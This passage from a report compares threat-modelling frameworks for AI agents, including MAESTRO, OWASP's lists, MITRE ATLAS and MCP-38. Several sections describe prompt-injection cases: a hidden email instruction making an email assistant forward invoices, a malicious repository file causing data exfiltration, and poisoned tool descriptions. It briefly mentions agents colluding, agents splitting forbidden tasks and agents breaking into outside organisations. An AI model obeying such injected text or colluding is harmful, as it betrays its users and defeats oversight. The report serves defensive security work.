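Layer 6 is the only layer Huang calls vertical, because security has to run through all the others. He assumes that AI agents do some of the security work, and the seven threats he lists for this layer all concern those agents. The list therefore doesn't apply to a company without such agents, even if its access controls are poor.

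Huang also names five types of cross-layer threat: supply chain attacks, lateral movement (using access to one part of a system to reach another), privilege escalation, data leakage, and goal misalignment that spreads between agents. In his main example, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure in Layer 4 and reaches a running agent. The attacker then puts malicious data into the agent's data store in Layer 2, which corrupts the model in Layer 1 at its next update.

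An analyst using MAESTRO follows six steps:

1. break the system into parts according to the seven layers, and define what the agents can do, what their goals are and how they interact;
2. use each layer's list to identify threats, adapting them to the system;
3. examine how the layers interact, to find threats that cross them;
4. judge the likelihood and impact of each threat, and rank them;
5. plan mitigations for the most important threats;
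6. put the mitigations in place, then keep monitoring the system and updating the threat model.

MAESTRO combines a layered architecture, a threat catalogue and a process. Huang left parts of it unfinished. He refers to a risk matrix for step 4 but does not define one, and he lists "extended security categories" as a principle but organises the threats by layer and offers no new categories.

Surprisingly, no layer's list includes collusion between agents or prompt injection, even though Huang criticises older frameworks for neglecting collusion. He mentions prompt injection only in a separate part of the post about eight common designs for agent systems, as a threat to chatbots that accept a wide range of inputs.

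### The email assistant in seven layers

An analyst could divide up the email assistant as follows.

| Layer | Part of the email assistant | A threat to consider |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The language model | A crafted email makes the model misread what the user wants |
| 2 | The agent's memory and the fetched messages | A stranger's text stays in the memory and distorts later answers |
| 3 | The code that runs the agent and calls the mail tool | A compromised library copies the user's emails |
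| 4 | The server and the stored password or key for the mailbox | An attacker takes over the server and reads the mailbox directly |
| 5 | Logs and monitoring | Private emails end up in logs that many employees can read |
| 6 | Access rights and approval rules | Nothing on Huang's list, because the assistant has no AI security agents |
| 7 | The user, the correspondents and the agent's use of the mail tool | An attacker changes the agent's goal, and it misuses its power to send mail |

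MAESTRO's layers cover parts of the system that the data flow diagram left out. The diagram had no libraries, server or logs, so none of its 40 STRIDE prompts led to the threats shown here for Layers 3, 4 and 5. A careful team could have drawn these parts, but STRIDE does not require this. MAESTRO's clearest advantage is therefore in answering "What are we working on?"

The extra coverage does not have to take longer. At five minutes each, Huang's 50 threats would take four hours and ten minutes. But eleven of them do not apply, because the assistant has no AI security agents and does not use a marketplace, an agent registry, agent discovery or a pricing scheme. That leaves 39, about the same number as the STRIDE prompts.

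The hidden instruction in a stranger's email is harder to find. It arrives in a fetched message (Layer 2), the model follows it (Layer 1), the agent's code passes on the command (Layer 3) and the mail tool sends the invoices (Layer 7). Step 3 is to look for chains like this, a step that STRIDE per element lacks, but Huang doesn't explain how to do it. Seven layers make 21 pairs to check, and this attack passes through four layers rather than two. Two of his cross-layer threats, data leakage and privilege escalation, describe the result of the attack, but none describes data that a model treats as an instruction. An analyst who already knows about prompt injection can trace the attack through the layers, but others could easily miss it.

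The analyst must also decide which sources to trust, because neither MAESTRO's layers nor its six steps mention trust boundaries. A team could therefore complete all six steps without asking whether to trust a stranger's email as much as the user's own request.

### From a blog post to an OWASP guide

In its first three months, MAESTRO spread mainly through Huang and organisations he worked with. On 17 February 2025, *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Rempe, 2025) recommended it to members of the Cloud Security Alliance on their online forum. It was also recommended by the newsletter Resilient Cyber, whose writer called Huang "my friend" and mentioned contributing to some of his books. By 24 March, the Alliance had published Huang's analysis of OpenAI's Responses API, an interface for developers.

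Huang's next analysis, *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework* (Huang and Habler, 2025), examined a protocol that AI agents use to find each other and exchange tasks. Huang and Habler placed the protocol mainly in Layer 3, then worked through the layers in order, describing each threat's vulnerability, route of attack, risk rating and mitigations. In one threat, an attacker's server poses as a trusted company's by publishing a false "agent card", the public file that describes an agent. They suggested ten mitigations, including signed cards and a public log of genuine ones. Their analysis is much more specific than anything in the original post, but it depends on their specialist knowledge of the protocol, so it is weak evidence that other people would find as much with the same seven layers.

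OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025), published on 23 April, applies OWASP's existing list of threats to systems in which several agents work together. TrustThink's catalogue entry for the guide (2025) describes it as combining that list with MAESTRO's layers, and mentions case studies of real systems. The guide therefore takes much of its content, including the types of threat, from OWASP and uses MAESTRO's layers as the places to look for those threats.

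The guide probably did more for MAESTRO's reputation than any other publication. *AI Agent threat modeling*, a post asking for opinions of the framework on a practitioners' forum, described it as "endorsed by OWASP". The same people work with both OWASP and the Alliance, though readers may count the two organisations as independent supporters. Huang was a core contributor to OWASP's Top 10 for language model applications before the guide appeared.

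### Products, courses and a playbook

Security companies began to adopt MAESTRO later in 2025. IriusRisk, which sells threat modelling software, added it to its product that September. A user opens a questionnaire about one component, such as a language model, and selects the layers that describe it (Esperón, 2025, *MAESTRO*). The software then imports the threats for those layers, with links to attack techniques and mitigations in MITRE ATLAS. The user doesn't have to look up each list but still has to choose the right layers. Esperón does not say how many customers use the feature.

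Snyk's *MAESTRO*, published in February 2026, illustrated the framework with an imaginary trading system that an attacker compromises at all seven layers. Snyk sells security software, and the article matches Snyk's products to the layers, then invites readers to try a new one for threat modelling. The consultancy Bishop Fox followed in June with its example of a flight-booking agent. Practical DevSecOps, which sells security courses and certifications, also has an introduction, Kumar's *MAESTRO*, last updated that month.

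These articles make the framework familiar to the companies' customers, but two use invented systems as examples. The suggested effort also varies widely. Snyk's programme takes a year, starting with three months of training, gap analysis and buying tools, while agentic-threat-modeling, an open project on GitHub, offers a "30-minute minimum viable threat model".

The GitHub project is a playbook based on MAESTRO and the OWASP guide. It replaces Huang's six steps with ten phases, including analyses of trust boundaries and likely attackers. People can read it as a document or open it in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which prompts them for details of their system and writes the threat model. Its *Overview* presents MAESTRO as a complement to OWASP's threat list. The playbook extends that list from 15 threats to 47 and adds 12 "blindspot vectors". According to the playbook, the numbers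 given to the added threats are its own and may differ from any that OWASP later assigns.

Some practitioners use MAESTRO for a narrower purpose. *Threat modeling agentic AI*, a consultant's guide, begins the search for threats with five zones where attacks enter or spread through an agent. It labels the threats with OWASP's numbers and uses MAESTRO's layers only to check that the analysis has covered the whole architecture.

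### TITO, a scanner for agents' code

TITO, short for "Threat In and Threat Out", is a free program that builds threat models from source code. Its creator, Steven Leath, and Huang described it on the Cloud Security Alliance's blog on 11 February 2026. TITO looks for signs of an AI agent, such as calls to a language model, a list of tools or a memory, and assigns them to MAESTRO layers. It then traces how data moves between the layers.

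Leath and Huang tested TITO on what they called a representative assistant, which could run commands, read and write files, browse the web, query a database and send notifications. TITO found 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats in about three seconds. In the most serious attack chain, a user's text went straight to the model, and the model's output went to the tools without a permission check, so a successful prompt injection would let an attacker run commands on the server. The assistant also saved its conversations, so a malicious instruction could affect later ones.

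The scan does not establish that its results depended on MAESTRO. Tracing data from an untrusted source to a dangerous command is an older technique, and a scanner could do it without MAESTRO's seven layers. TITO also covers only the first three layers, because it reads code and much of what the other four cover is outside the code.

Leath and Huang acknowledge that most of the teams they had worked with had read about MAESTRO, "nodded along" and gone back to the scanners they already used. Leath has a reason to emphasise this problem, since his tool is meant to solve it, but Huang has no reason to understate his own framework's success. Teams can also set TITO to block any code change that introduces a critical threat. Doing so makes a MAESTRO scan compulsory for that team, which is the closest any of these uses comes to a requirement.

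### Uses in research

The network-monitoring study *Securing Agentic AI* is one of the clearest independent uses. Three researchers at Texas Tech University built a prototype agent that watches network traffic, assigned its parts to the seven layers and rated ten threats. They scored likelihood, impact and exploitability from 1 to 3 and multiplied the results:

risk = likelihood × impact × exploitability

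Exhausting the agent's computing resources scored 27, the maximum. To test this threat, the researchers replayed recorded attack traffic at 10,000 packets per second. The agent's updates had arrived every five or six seconds, but the gap grew to as long as 13 seconds. In a second test, the researchers tampered with the log file the agent used as its memory. They concluded that MAESTRO was "viable" for mapping threats in practice. The tests confirm that the prototype was vulnerable, but the traffic would have slowed it whichever framework the researchers had chosen, and denial of service is already one of STRIDE's six categories.

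Huang was more directly involved in AAGATE, a platform for supervising AI agents while they run. It follows NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST leaves the technical methods open. *AAGATE* (Huang, Lambros and colleagues, 2025) uses MAESTRO for the "map" function and applies it to the platform itself, beginning with the language model in Layer 1. The link to NIST's guide may make MAESTRO look more official, although NIST did not choose it. At least two of Huang's ten co-authors also worked with OWASP.

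Other researchers have used MAESTRO's layers to organise their analysis. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) examines agents that write a program to call their tools instead of calling them one by one. It traces attacks through the layers and adds three levels of trust. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) applies MAESTRO to Google's payments protocol for AI agents. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) says that MAESTRO-style analysis can help detect attacks sooner, but that the evaluations "remain system specific".

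The table separates uses that involved Huang or the Alliance from the rest.

| Date | Use | Did Huang or the Alliance take part? | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Rempe's message to members | Yes | Mentioned |
| March 2025 | Analysis of OpenAI's Responses API | Yes | Used by its creator on a real product |
| April 2025 | OWASP's multi-agent guide | Huang contributed to another OWASP project | Used in case studies |
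| April 2025 | Huang and Habler's protocol analysis | Yes | Used by its creator on a real protocol |
| 2025 | *Securing Agentic AI* | No | Used on a prototype |
| September 2025 | IriusRisk's software | Neither is named | Available to customers |
| October 2025 | AAGATE | Yes | Used by its creator on his own platform |
| By February 2026 | agentic-threat-modeling's playbook | Neither is named | Available to anyone |
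| February 2026 | Snyk's article | Neither is named | Mentioned, with an invented example |
| February 2026 | TITO | Yes | Used on agents' code |
| June 2026 | Bishop Fox's article | No | Mentioned, with an invented example |
| August 2026 | Aviv and colleagues' payments study | No, but one author works at Habler's company, Intuit | Used on a protocol, with a test system |

Independent interest in MAESTRO began within months of the original post. The strongest evidence of independent use comes from the two academic studies, but in both, the researchers tested systems they had built themselves. None of the entries is an assessment for a paying client, as Trail of Bits' audit of Comet was, although consultancies keep most of that work confidential. None of the entries shows a rule, contract or employer requiring MAESTRO by name.

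### One name, several sets of layers

People changed MAESTRO as it spread, often apparently without noticing. ai-blackteam's *CSA MAESTRO*, which matches attacks to the layers, expands the end of the acronym as "Threat and Risk Operations" and calls Layer 4 "Tool Integration" instead of deployment and infrastructure. Kumar lists "orchestration" where Huang has security and compliance, and *CSA MAESTRO / CSA Agentic Trust Framework* calls Layer 1 "Data". *Securing Agentic AI* gives the layers as input, memory, reasoning, planning and action execution, then lists Huang's seven correctly a few pages later.

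Huang's own publications also differ on what the layers cover. In February 2025, every threat in Layer 6 concerned AI security agents. By the end of April, he and Habler were using the layer for authentication, access controls and privacy policies, which suits its name better. In the post about TITO, Layer 4 covers an agent's use of tools, much as it does for ai-blackteam.

These differences matter when somebody reports a finding by layer number, because the number, unlike a letter in STRIDE, doesn't remind people what it stands for. If the email assistant's mail tool has too many permissions, an analyst using ai-blackteam's list would call this a Layer 4 problem, while one using Huang's original list might put it in Layer 7. Bishop Fox's article treats excessive permissions as a Layer 6 threat in one place and a Layer 4 issue in another.

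Prompt injection has no fixed place, because Huang didn't give it one.

| Analysis | Threat | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance's post on TITO | A user's text takes control of the model | 1 |
| Snyk | Instructions hidden in messages between agents | 3 |
| Bishop Fox | Instructions hidden in a travel company's data | 7 |
| Huang and Habler | Malicious content in messages between agents | 1, 2 and 3, as three separate threats |

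A single team can have the same difficulty. *Securing Agentic AI* assigns its ten threats to layers in two tables, and four of the threats have different layers in the second table. A compromised supplier, for instance, is in Layer 6 in the first table and Layer 2 in the second.

This matters little to teams that use the layers only to help them find threats, because two analysts who file the hidden instruction under different layers have both found it. Huang and Habler's repetition even has some value, because they propose output checks for the first version of the threat, records of where data came from for the second and digital signatures for the third. But nobody can reliably compare two reports by counting the threats in each layer, or tell from "Layer 4" alone what a supplier has checked.

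MAESTRO has no official specification with version numbers, though one would help. In the TITO post, Leath and Huang said that the Cloud Security Alliance was "actively evolving" MAESTRO in response to feedback, but nobody appears to have published a revised version in 2026. That February, the agentic-threat-modeling playbook still listed the February 2025 text as current, and in June Bishop Fox was using Huang's original threat lists almost word for word. In November, OWASP released second versions of two other guides but still offered version 1.0 of the multi-agent one. Huang has kept applying the framework to new cases, including the agent software OpenClaw in February 2026 and, in a later post for the Alliance, incidents in which agents under evaluation broke into outside organisations.

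### Too complicated, or incomplete?

Critics have questioned whether MAESTRO suits ordinary developers. In *Decoding Mastro*, a 2025 episode of the Security Table podcast, Tarandach, Coles and Romeo compared it with STRIDE and PASTA and discussed its "potential complexity for developers". A developer has to learn seven layers, some with unfamiliar names, and consider 50 threats before looking for combinations. This is a serious concern if Shostack is right that engineers get about two hours of training.

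The playbook's half-hour version is one way to make the lists easier to use, and software is another. IriusRisk's users fill in a questionnaire, and TITO's users type a command. People still have to make the hardest judgements. IriusRisk's users must know which layers describe a component, and somebody has to decide what to do about TITO's findings, which came with 204 recommended mitigations for one moderately complex agent. There seem to be no published trials of how well novices do with any of these versions.

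MAESTRO arguably follows most of Shostack's Four Question Framework, although he rates it so hard to learn on the grounds that it does not. Step 1 covers what the team is working on, steps 2 and 3 cover what can go wrong, and steps 4 and 5 cover what to do about it. Only "Did we do a good job?" lacks a clear equivalent, since step 6 is about monitoring the system, not judging the analysis. The number of layers and threats is a better reason for the rating than the order of the steps.

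Other critics want MAESTRO to cover more. In *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) compared the OWASP guide with research on groups of AI agents. They identified 17 threats to add, ten missing from the guide and seven only partly covered. They called the additions extensions to the "Maestro taxonomy", although they were reviewing OWASP's version and not Huang's original post.

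Many of the threats that Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt describe arise between agents that are each working normally. A planning agent may pass on a vague goal, and each agent that receives it may change it slightly until the final action is wrong. An agent that checks work may inherit permission to carry it out. An attacker may also split a forbidden task between two agents so that neither breaks its own rules. Another threat is collusion, in which a checking agent approves everything another agent produces because both then score well.

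These are plausible gaps in a framework meant for multi-agent systems, and several are failures that can happen without an attacker. But the two researchers found them by comparing lists, which does not show that teams using the guide overlook such problems in practice. Huang could add the new threats without changing his layers, and he asked readers of the original post to contribute. But adding all 17 would lengthen his list from 50 threats to 67, giving developers even more to learn.

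## What part do the OWASP lists and MITRE ATLAS play?

STRIDE's categories and MAESTRO's layers help a team decide where to look for threats, but the team also needs to know which attacks exist, including those, such as prompt injection, that MAESTRO's own lists leave out. Threat catalogues describe these attacks, and the most prominent in AI security are OWASP's lists and MITRE's ATLAS.

### How OWASP ranks ten risks

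The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks the risks in software built on large language models (LLMs). OWASP issued the first edition in 2023, the 2025 edition in November 2024 and the 2026 edition in August 2026. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the 2025 edition dropped model theft and added two categories, while the 2026 edition kept all ten categories and reordered eight.

| Risk | 2025 | 2026 | What can go wrong |
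|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | Text makes the model behave in ways its developer did not intend |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Private data reaches people who should not see it |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | The model has more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | A model, data set or library from a supplier is unsafe |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 | An attacker corrupts the training data or the model |
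| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | Requests run up huge costs or exhaust the system |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | People or programs act on a convincing wrong answer |
| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 | 8 | Outsiders read instructions and other text meant only for the model |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 | The store from which the model retrieves documents has flaws |
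| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 | Other software trusts the model's output without checking it |

Hundreds of practitioners vote on which risks matter most, and before 2026 the ranking depended on their judgement alone. For the new edition, the project compared the vote with recorded incidents. ReversingLabs, a security company, reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Of these, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail for the project's classifiers to sort. The vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. The project's leaders chose these weights so that one noisy year of data would not outweigh practitioners' judgement.

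The most useful differences between the vote and the incident record concern prompt injection and misinformation. Practitioners put prompt injection first, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP explains that teams defend against it so hard that few clear cases reach a public database. This is plausible but hard to test, since a high count would also have justified first place. Practitioners may instead overrate the risk, or people may record an injection under its result, such as a data leak. Misinformation came near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident record, perhaps partly because the database of AI harms can include mistakes that involve no security flaw.

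The weights cannot have applied to simple ranks. If they had, the formula would have been:

combined rank = 0.75 × rank in the vote + 0.25 × rank by incidents

Prompt injection came first in the vote and eleventh at best by incidents, so it would have scored 3.5 or worse. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) says that the vote and the incident data fully agreed on sensitive information disclosure. If disclosure came second in both, it would have scored 2 and taken first place. OWASP must therefore have either combined scores that were finer than ranks, with prompt injection presumably winning the vote by a wide margin, or adjusted the result.

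### OWASP's lists for agents

In February 2025, OWASP published a list of 15 threats to AI agents, including memory poisoning, tool misuse and rogue agents. Experts drew it up without a public vote. The list also includes questions about the system, such as whether the agent relies on stored memory and whether several agents interact. For the email assistant, a team would answer yes to the first and no to the second, so it could skip the threats that arise only between agents. These questions make the list more like an elicitation method than OWASP's two Top 10s are.

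The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications followed in December 2025. Its entries include agent goal hijack (ASI01), identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) and unexpected code execution (ASI05). Invicti explains that OWASP now uses its LLM Top 10 for a model that is a component of an application, and the agentic list for a model that acts, with tools, memory and effects on other systems. The email assistant's model fits both descriptions, so its developers need both lists.

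The incidents now support at least one of OWASP's concerns about agents. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third on the LLM list. Michael Bargury of Zenity says in OWASP (2026), the project's announcement of the new edition, that expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly on this risk. Bargury has a commercial interest, since Zenity sells security for agents. More importantly, excessive agency is one broad category, so support for it does not validate each of the ten agentic entries.

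*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes two more specific cases involving the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect language models to outside tools. In one, a malicious file in a public GitHub repository made a developer's assistant copy data from private repositories. In the other, a flaw in a widely used MCP program let a hostile server run commands on users' computers. The paper calls both real-world incidents, but Shen and colleagues' later paper on *MCPThreatHive* describes the GitHub case as a vulnerability that "demonstrated" the attack, so it is unclear whether any criminal used it.

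Poireault (2026) reports in *Infosecurity Europe* that OWASP also formed an Agentic Research Council in June 2026 to connect academic work with the practical problems of securing agents.

### How MITRE keeps ATLAS current

ATLAS groups attacks by tactic, without ranking them or putting them to a vote. A tactic is what an attacker wants to achieve at a given stage, such as stealing data. Each tactic has techniques for achieving it, and some techniques have more specific sub-techniques. Case studies show how attackers or researchers combined techniques against a particular system.

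MITRE publishes the ATLAS entries, but many of the ideas come from outside MITRE. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, thank 16 companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase, for contributing to the phase of work that ended in April 2026. That phase produced more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. Others can propose entries through the website.

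Since September 2025, MITRE has also graded the evidence for each technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels:

- feasible, if it has worked in research;
- demonstrated, if it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system;
- realized, if an attacker has used it in a real incident.

A laboratory result is enough for a technique to be included in MITRE ATLAS, but users can filter out techniques that have only been shown in a laboratory. They cannot filter OWASP's ranking this way, because it combines evidence and opinion into a single position for each entry.

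ATLAS also changes much faster. MITRE updated it 18 times between June 2021 and October 2025, about once every three months, and has since moved to monthly releases. It had 66 techniques and 33 case studies in September 2025. By November it had 84 techniques and 42 case studies, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. MITRE now also has a quicker process for major incidents, which produces a "rapid response report".

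Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) and OWASP's *AI Exchange* have less influence as lists of numbered threats. Google introduced SAIF in 2023 and decides what goes into it. *AI Security Moves to Blast Radius Containment* (Blake, 2026) dates a SAIF update to January 2026. The *AI Exchange* is separate from OWASP's Top 10s and has 384 pages of guidance. It takes contributions from the public, relies on a think tank of selected experts and changes continuously. Its depth makes it more useful for designing defences than for giving a finding a short label.

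### Prompt injection in the catalogues

The attack on the email assistant shows how a catalogue differs from an elicitation method. In this attack, a stranger's hidden instruction makes the agent forward the user's invoices.

OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* classes this as an indirect prompt injection because the text comes from an external source rather than the user. One of its nine example scenarios is a real flaw in an email assistant. It lists seven types of mitigation, including restricting the model's permissions and requiring a person to approve risky actions, either of which could keep the invoices from leaving. Another mitigation is to instruct the model to ignore attempts to change its instructions, which a team using Shostack's anthropomorphisation prompt would question. OWASP accepts that there may be no foolproof way to prevent prompt injection, and the 2026 edition advises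 developers to build systems in which "nothing important breaks" when somebody fools the model.

ATLAS lists the attack as technique AML.T0051. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* presents it as a step in an operation, where it can give an attacker a foothold for further actions. The sub-technique AML.T0051.001 covers instructions that arrive through a separate data source. PromptRiskDB's copy of the catalogue grades the whole technique "realized", but its *Indirect* entry grades the sub-technique only "demonstrated". An analyst estimating how likely the attack on the email assistant is should therefore check the sub-technique's entry.

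An elicitation method starts with the assistant. PHANTOM-B, for example, leads a team to ask whether a stranger's email could make the agent send or delete mail. The answer depends on the design, and would be no if the agent could only read mail. Asking "Are we exposed to LLM01?" is less useful because the answer is yes for almost any application that reads text from strangers.

The catalogues also define prompt injection slightly differently. In another of OWASP's examples, a company hides an instruction in a job advertisement to detect applications written by AI. An applicant who asks a language model to improve a CV triggers the instruction by accident. OWASP counts this as prompt injection, but it doesn't fit the ATLAS technique, which requires an adversary.

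### Have catalogues become the common reference?

People who use very different methods refer to the same catalogues. Nagaraja and Bahsi compiled their threats from ATLAS and OWASP before applying STRIDE. The 2026 version of STRIDE-AI draws on both, and IriusRisk's software links MAESTRO's threats to ATLAS. Researchers studying small companies have evaluated other frameworks against the OWASP list.

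Tools also build in these identifiers. In MCPThreatHive, a language model chooses the STRIDE category for each threat, but a fixed table supplies the OWASP categories so that the model cannot invent them. MISP, a free platform for exchanging threat information, includes ATLAS techniques in its shared data. An organisation can attach an ATLAS technique to a report and expect another organisation to understand it, which is a direct network effect that STRIDE mostly lacks.

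OWASP's own figures are weaker evidence. It counted more than 10,000 downloads of the 2026 list in 48 hours and 30,000 members on LinkedIn, but neither number shows that anybody has applied the list to a system. The catalogues are also not entirely independent of each other, since Zenity helped MITRE develop techniques for attacking agents and supports OWASP's list. Many of OWASP's sponsors sell defences against the risks it ranks.

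NIST, a government body, may yet provide a competing vocabulary. Its draft *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), published in November, sets out a taxonomy of attacks intended as a "common language" that can inform other standards.

There is good evidence that catalogues have become the common vocabulary, but little that they have replaced methods. Even people who write catalogues need a method for finding threats. Shen and colleagues looked for threats to MCP by dividing the protocol into four surfaces and asking what an attacker could "control, inject, forge, or exhaust" at each one. That question elicits threats in much the same way as STRIDE's six categories.

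### How crosswalks let frameworks coexist

Shen and colleagues' catalogue, MCP-38, contains 38 threats. They developed it in four phases:

1. examine each part of the protocol and list what could go wrong;
2. compare each candidate with existing frameworks, and record whether they cover it fully, partly or not at all;
3. remove candidates that nobody has shown to work, either in a laboratory or in practice;
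4. group the rest by the type of defence they need.

A published crosswalk maps MCP-38's 38 threats to STRIDE and both OWASP Top 10s, so that people can use MCP-38 without "discarding familiar reference points". The economics of networks predicts this kind of compatibility between a new framework and established ones.

OWASP also publishes crosswalks, although its lists are well established. An appendix to the 2026 LLM list maps the ten risks to nine other resources. Three are from OWASP itself, three from MITRE, two from NIST and one, a set of controls, from the Cloud Security Alliance. None is a method for eliciting threats. The appendix leaves out STRIDE and MAESTRO, which the Alliance also published. These choices suggest that the maintainers want the list to fit alongside other catalogues, controls and scores, and to let teams choose how they look for threats.

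### What gets lost in translation

A crosswalk from a detailed catalogue to a broad one discards detail. If each of MCP-38's threats were mapped to a single entry in an OWASP Top 10, at least one entry would cover four or more. Some of the lost distinctions affect which defence to use. An attacker can hide instructions in a tool's description or in a document that the tool fetches, and OWASP would call both prompt injection. Shen and colleagues recommend checking tool descriptions to counter the first attack and isolating outside content to counter the second. A report that lists only LLM01, OWASP's code for prompt injection, does not show which defence is needed.

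In other cases no category fits well. MCP-38 includes the "rug pull", in which a tool behaves well until users trust it and then changes. Shen and colleagues found that this fit several agentic categories but matched none precisely. Poisoned tool descriptions would have to go under "supply chain compromise" in ATT&CK, although the attack works quite differently. A single threat can also match several entries in one list. *Prompt injection*, a draft for a certification scheme run by HITRUST, cross-references the threat to documents from at least four vendors and matches it to three entries in Databricks' list alone.

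A matching entry may also contain nothing useful. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, has a page for LLM Prompt Injection, but the page lists none of the artefacts that D3FEND uses to connect attacks to defences. A table could therefore record, accurately, that D3FEND covers the technique, even though the page doesn't show an engineer how to stop it.

New editions cause the most avoidable errors. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* warns that LLM06 meant excessive agency in 2025 and means unbounded consumption in 2026. Eight of the ten numbers changed meaning, so much of MCP-38's crosswalk, published in March 2026 for the 2025 list, was out of date five months later. A customer's questionnaire that asks about "LLM06" without a year is now ambiguous. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, found on 12 August that the list's main page still showed the 2025 edition and said there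 was no newer one. OWASP has reduced part of the problem by stating in its appendix which version of each framework it used.

Crosswalks can also make a new catalogue look more necessary than it is. Shen and colleagues conclude that prior work does not adequately capture MCP's main threats, and in their comparison table only MCP-38 fully meets every criterion. The table includes ATT&CK but not ATLAS, which already had techniques for prompt injection, poisoned context and data theft through an agent's tools. Their complaint that ATT&CK cannot express such attacks has become less accurate since version 20 added prompt injection in October 2026, as 三村 (2026) reports in *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*.

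### Overlap, duplication and distance from the design

The entries in OWASP's lists overlap heavily. The hidden instruction in the email assistant is prompt injection by its cause, sensitive information disclosure by its result, and excessive agency because the agent can send mail without approval. On the agentic list, it is also goal hijack and tool misuse. A report that used all five labels could make one attack look like several. OWASP's maintainers respond by cross-referencing the lists and presenting them as complementary. They also treat some risks as contributing to others, such as hidden context exposure, which matters mainly because it makes other attacks easier.

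Much of the content also resembles ordinary security. Unsafe suppliers, unchecked output and excessive permissions were problems long before language models, and the 2026 entry on output handling now covers terminal control codes. OWASP accepts the connection and maps its risks to CWE, MITRE's catalogue of common software weaknesses. Its central advice, to limit what a manipulated model can reach, is also ordinary security. Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that this advice is sound because permissions can be strict even when a model's behaviour is unpredictable. Larry Maccherone, who runs the software firm Lumenize, agrees in principle but expects companies to respond by adding more and more approval steps. Maccherone would rather give agents enough freedom to find and repair their own faults.

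The main limitation is that a catalogue contains nothing about the system under review. LLM01 is the same entry for the email assistant as for a chatbot that can only talk, although a successful attack could do far more damage through the assistant. An industry-wide ranking cannot determine which risk matters most in one product. OWASP's February 2025 questions help a little because they depend on what the agent can do, but they do not identify the data flow or permission that needs to change.

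According to Real Python, security teams use the LLM list as a coverage checklist for threat modelling and simulated attacks. For the email assistant, a team could work through its diagram first and then go down the ten risks to see what it had missed. Under unbounded consumption, the team might ask whether a stranger could run up the company's bill by sending thousands of long emails. To answer, it would have to go back to the diagram and check whether anything limits how much mail the agent reads.

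## How do practitioners choose, combine and automate frameworks?

Most field studies of threat modelling predate AI agents, and none measures precisely how many teams follow a framework as written. Across these studies, practitioners name STRIDE more often than any other method and adapt it freely. Since 2023, many practitioners have begun using language models for part of the work, and several of the best-known tools for this organise their results by STRIDE's six categories.

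### Threat modelling inside organisations

*The Battle for New York* (2018) describes how Rock Stevens and colleagues introduced threat modelling to New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computers. They trained 25 practitioners in Center of Gravity, a military planning method that starts with the asset that everything else depends on. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (Tuma and Mbaka, 2022) notes that few people had used the method to analyse software. A month after the training, 20 of the 25 practitioners were using it in their daily work. An employer can therefore get staff to use an unfamiliar method by teaching it, although the study had no comparison group that learned STRIDE.

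Karin Bernsmed and colleagues studied the use of STRIDE in agile development, where teams plan and release software in short cycles. According to Tuma and Mbaka, the case study covered five projects at one company and identified 21 challenges to adopting Microsoft's approach. The researchers concluded that agile teams need to properly understand how to find threats before STRIDE is very useful to them.

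*Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account. It draws on interviews with 13 security staff from seven organisations in energy, finance, shipping, transport and the public sector, each with thousands of employees. The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre sponsored the study, helped to choose its questions and supplied the first contacts, so the sample leans towards organisations that already deal with a government security agency. The researchers also gave the Centre a longer report, *Threat modeling in Dutch organizations* (Sion, Verreydt and Yskout, 2023). The interviews ended in February 2023, before most companies had built anything with a language model.

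Participants mentioned STRIDE most often as their method for finding threats. One said they chose it because "it's very easy to explain and very accessible". In most of the organisations, somebody on the security team, often a former penetration tester, had introduced threat modelling within the previous five or six years after reading about it, for example in Shostack's textbook. Nobody described a formal comparison of methods. Participants preferred to pick one method and keep it, because otherwise a session could turn into a debate about form.

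Some teams applied STRIDE systematically, using the table that matches threats to diagram elements, while others used its six threat categories as a loose guide and stopped when they ran out of ideas. Several participants said that staff did similar security work without calling it threat modelling. A few organisations used PASTA when they needed it. Many participants thought that starting the analysis mattered more than the choice of method, and one told teams, "You can't really do something wrong."

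Participants found STRIDE cumbersome in short development cycles, and one complained that the time it takes "increases exponentially" with the number of data flows. In STRIDE per element, the growth is linear because each extra data flow adds three prompts, but that may still be too much for a two-hour meeting.

Organisations seldom made threat modelling compulsory, except for some sensitive applications. Participants feared that teams would treat a compulsory exercise as a formality. Teams mostly did it only once, often on software that was already running, and whether they followed up the results usually depended on their goodwill. Still, participants said that in one case a threat model made while buying software later prevented a ransomware attack.

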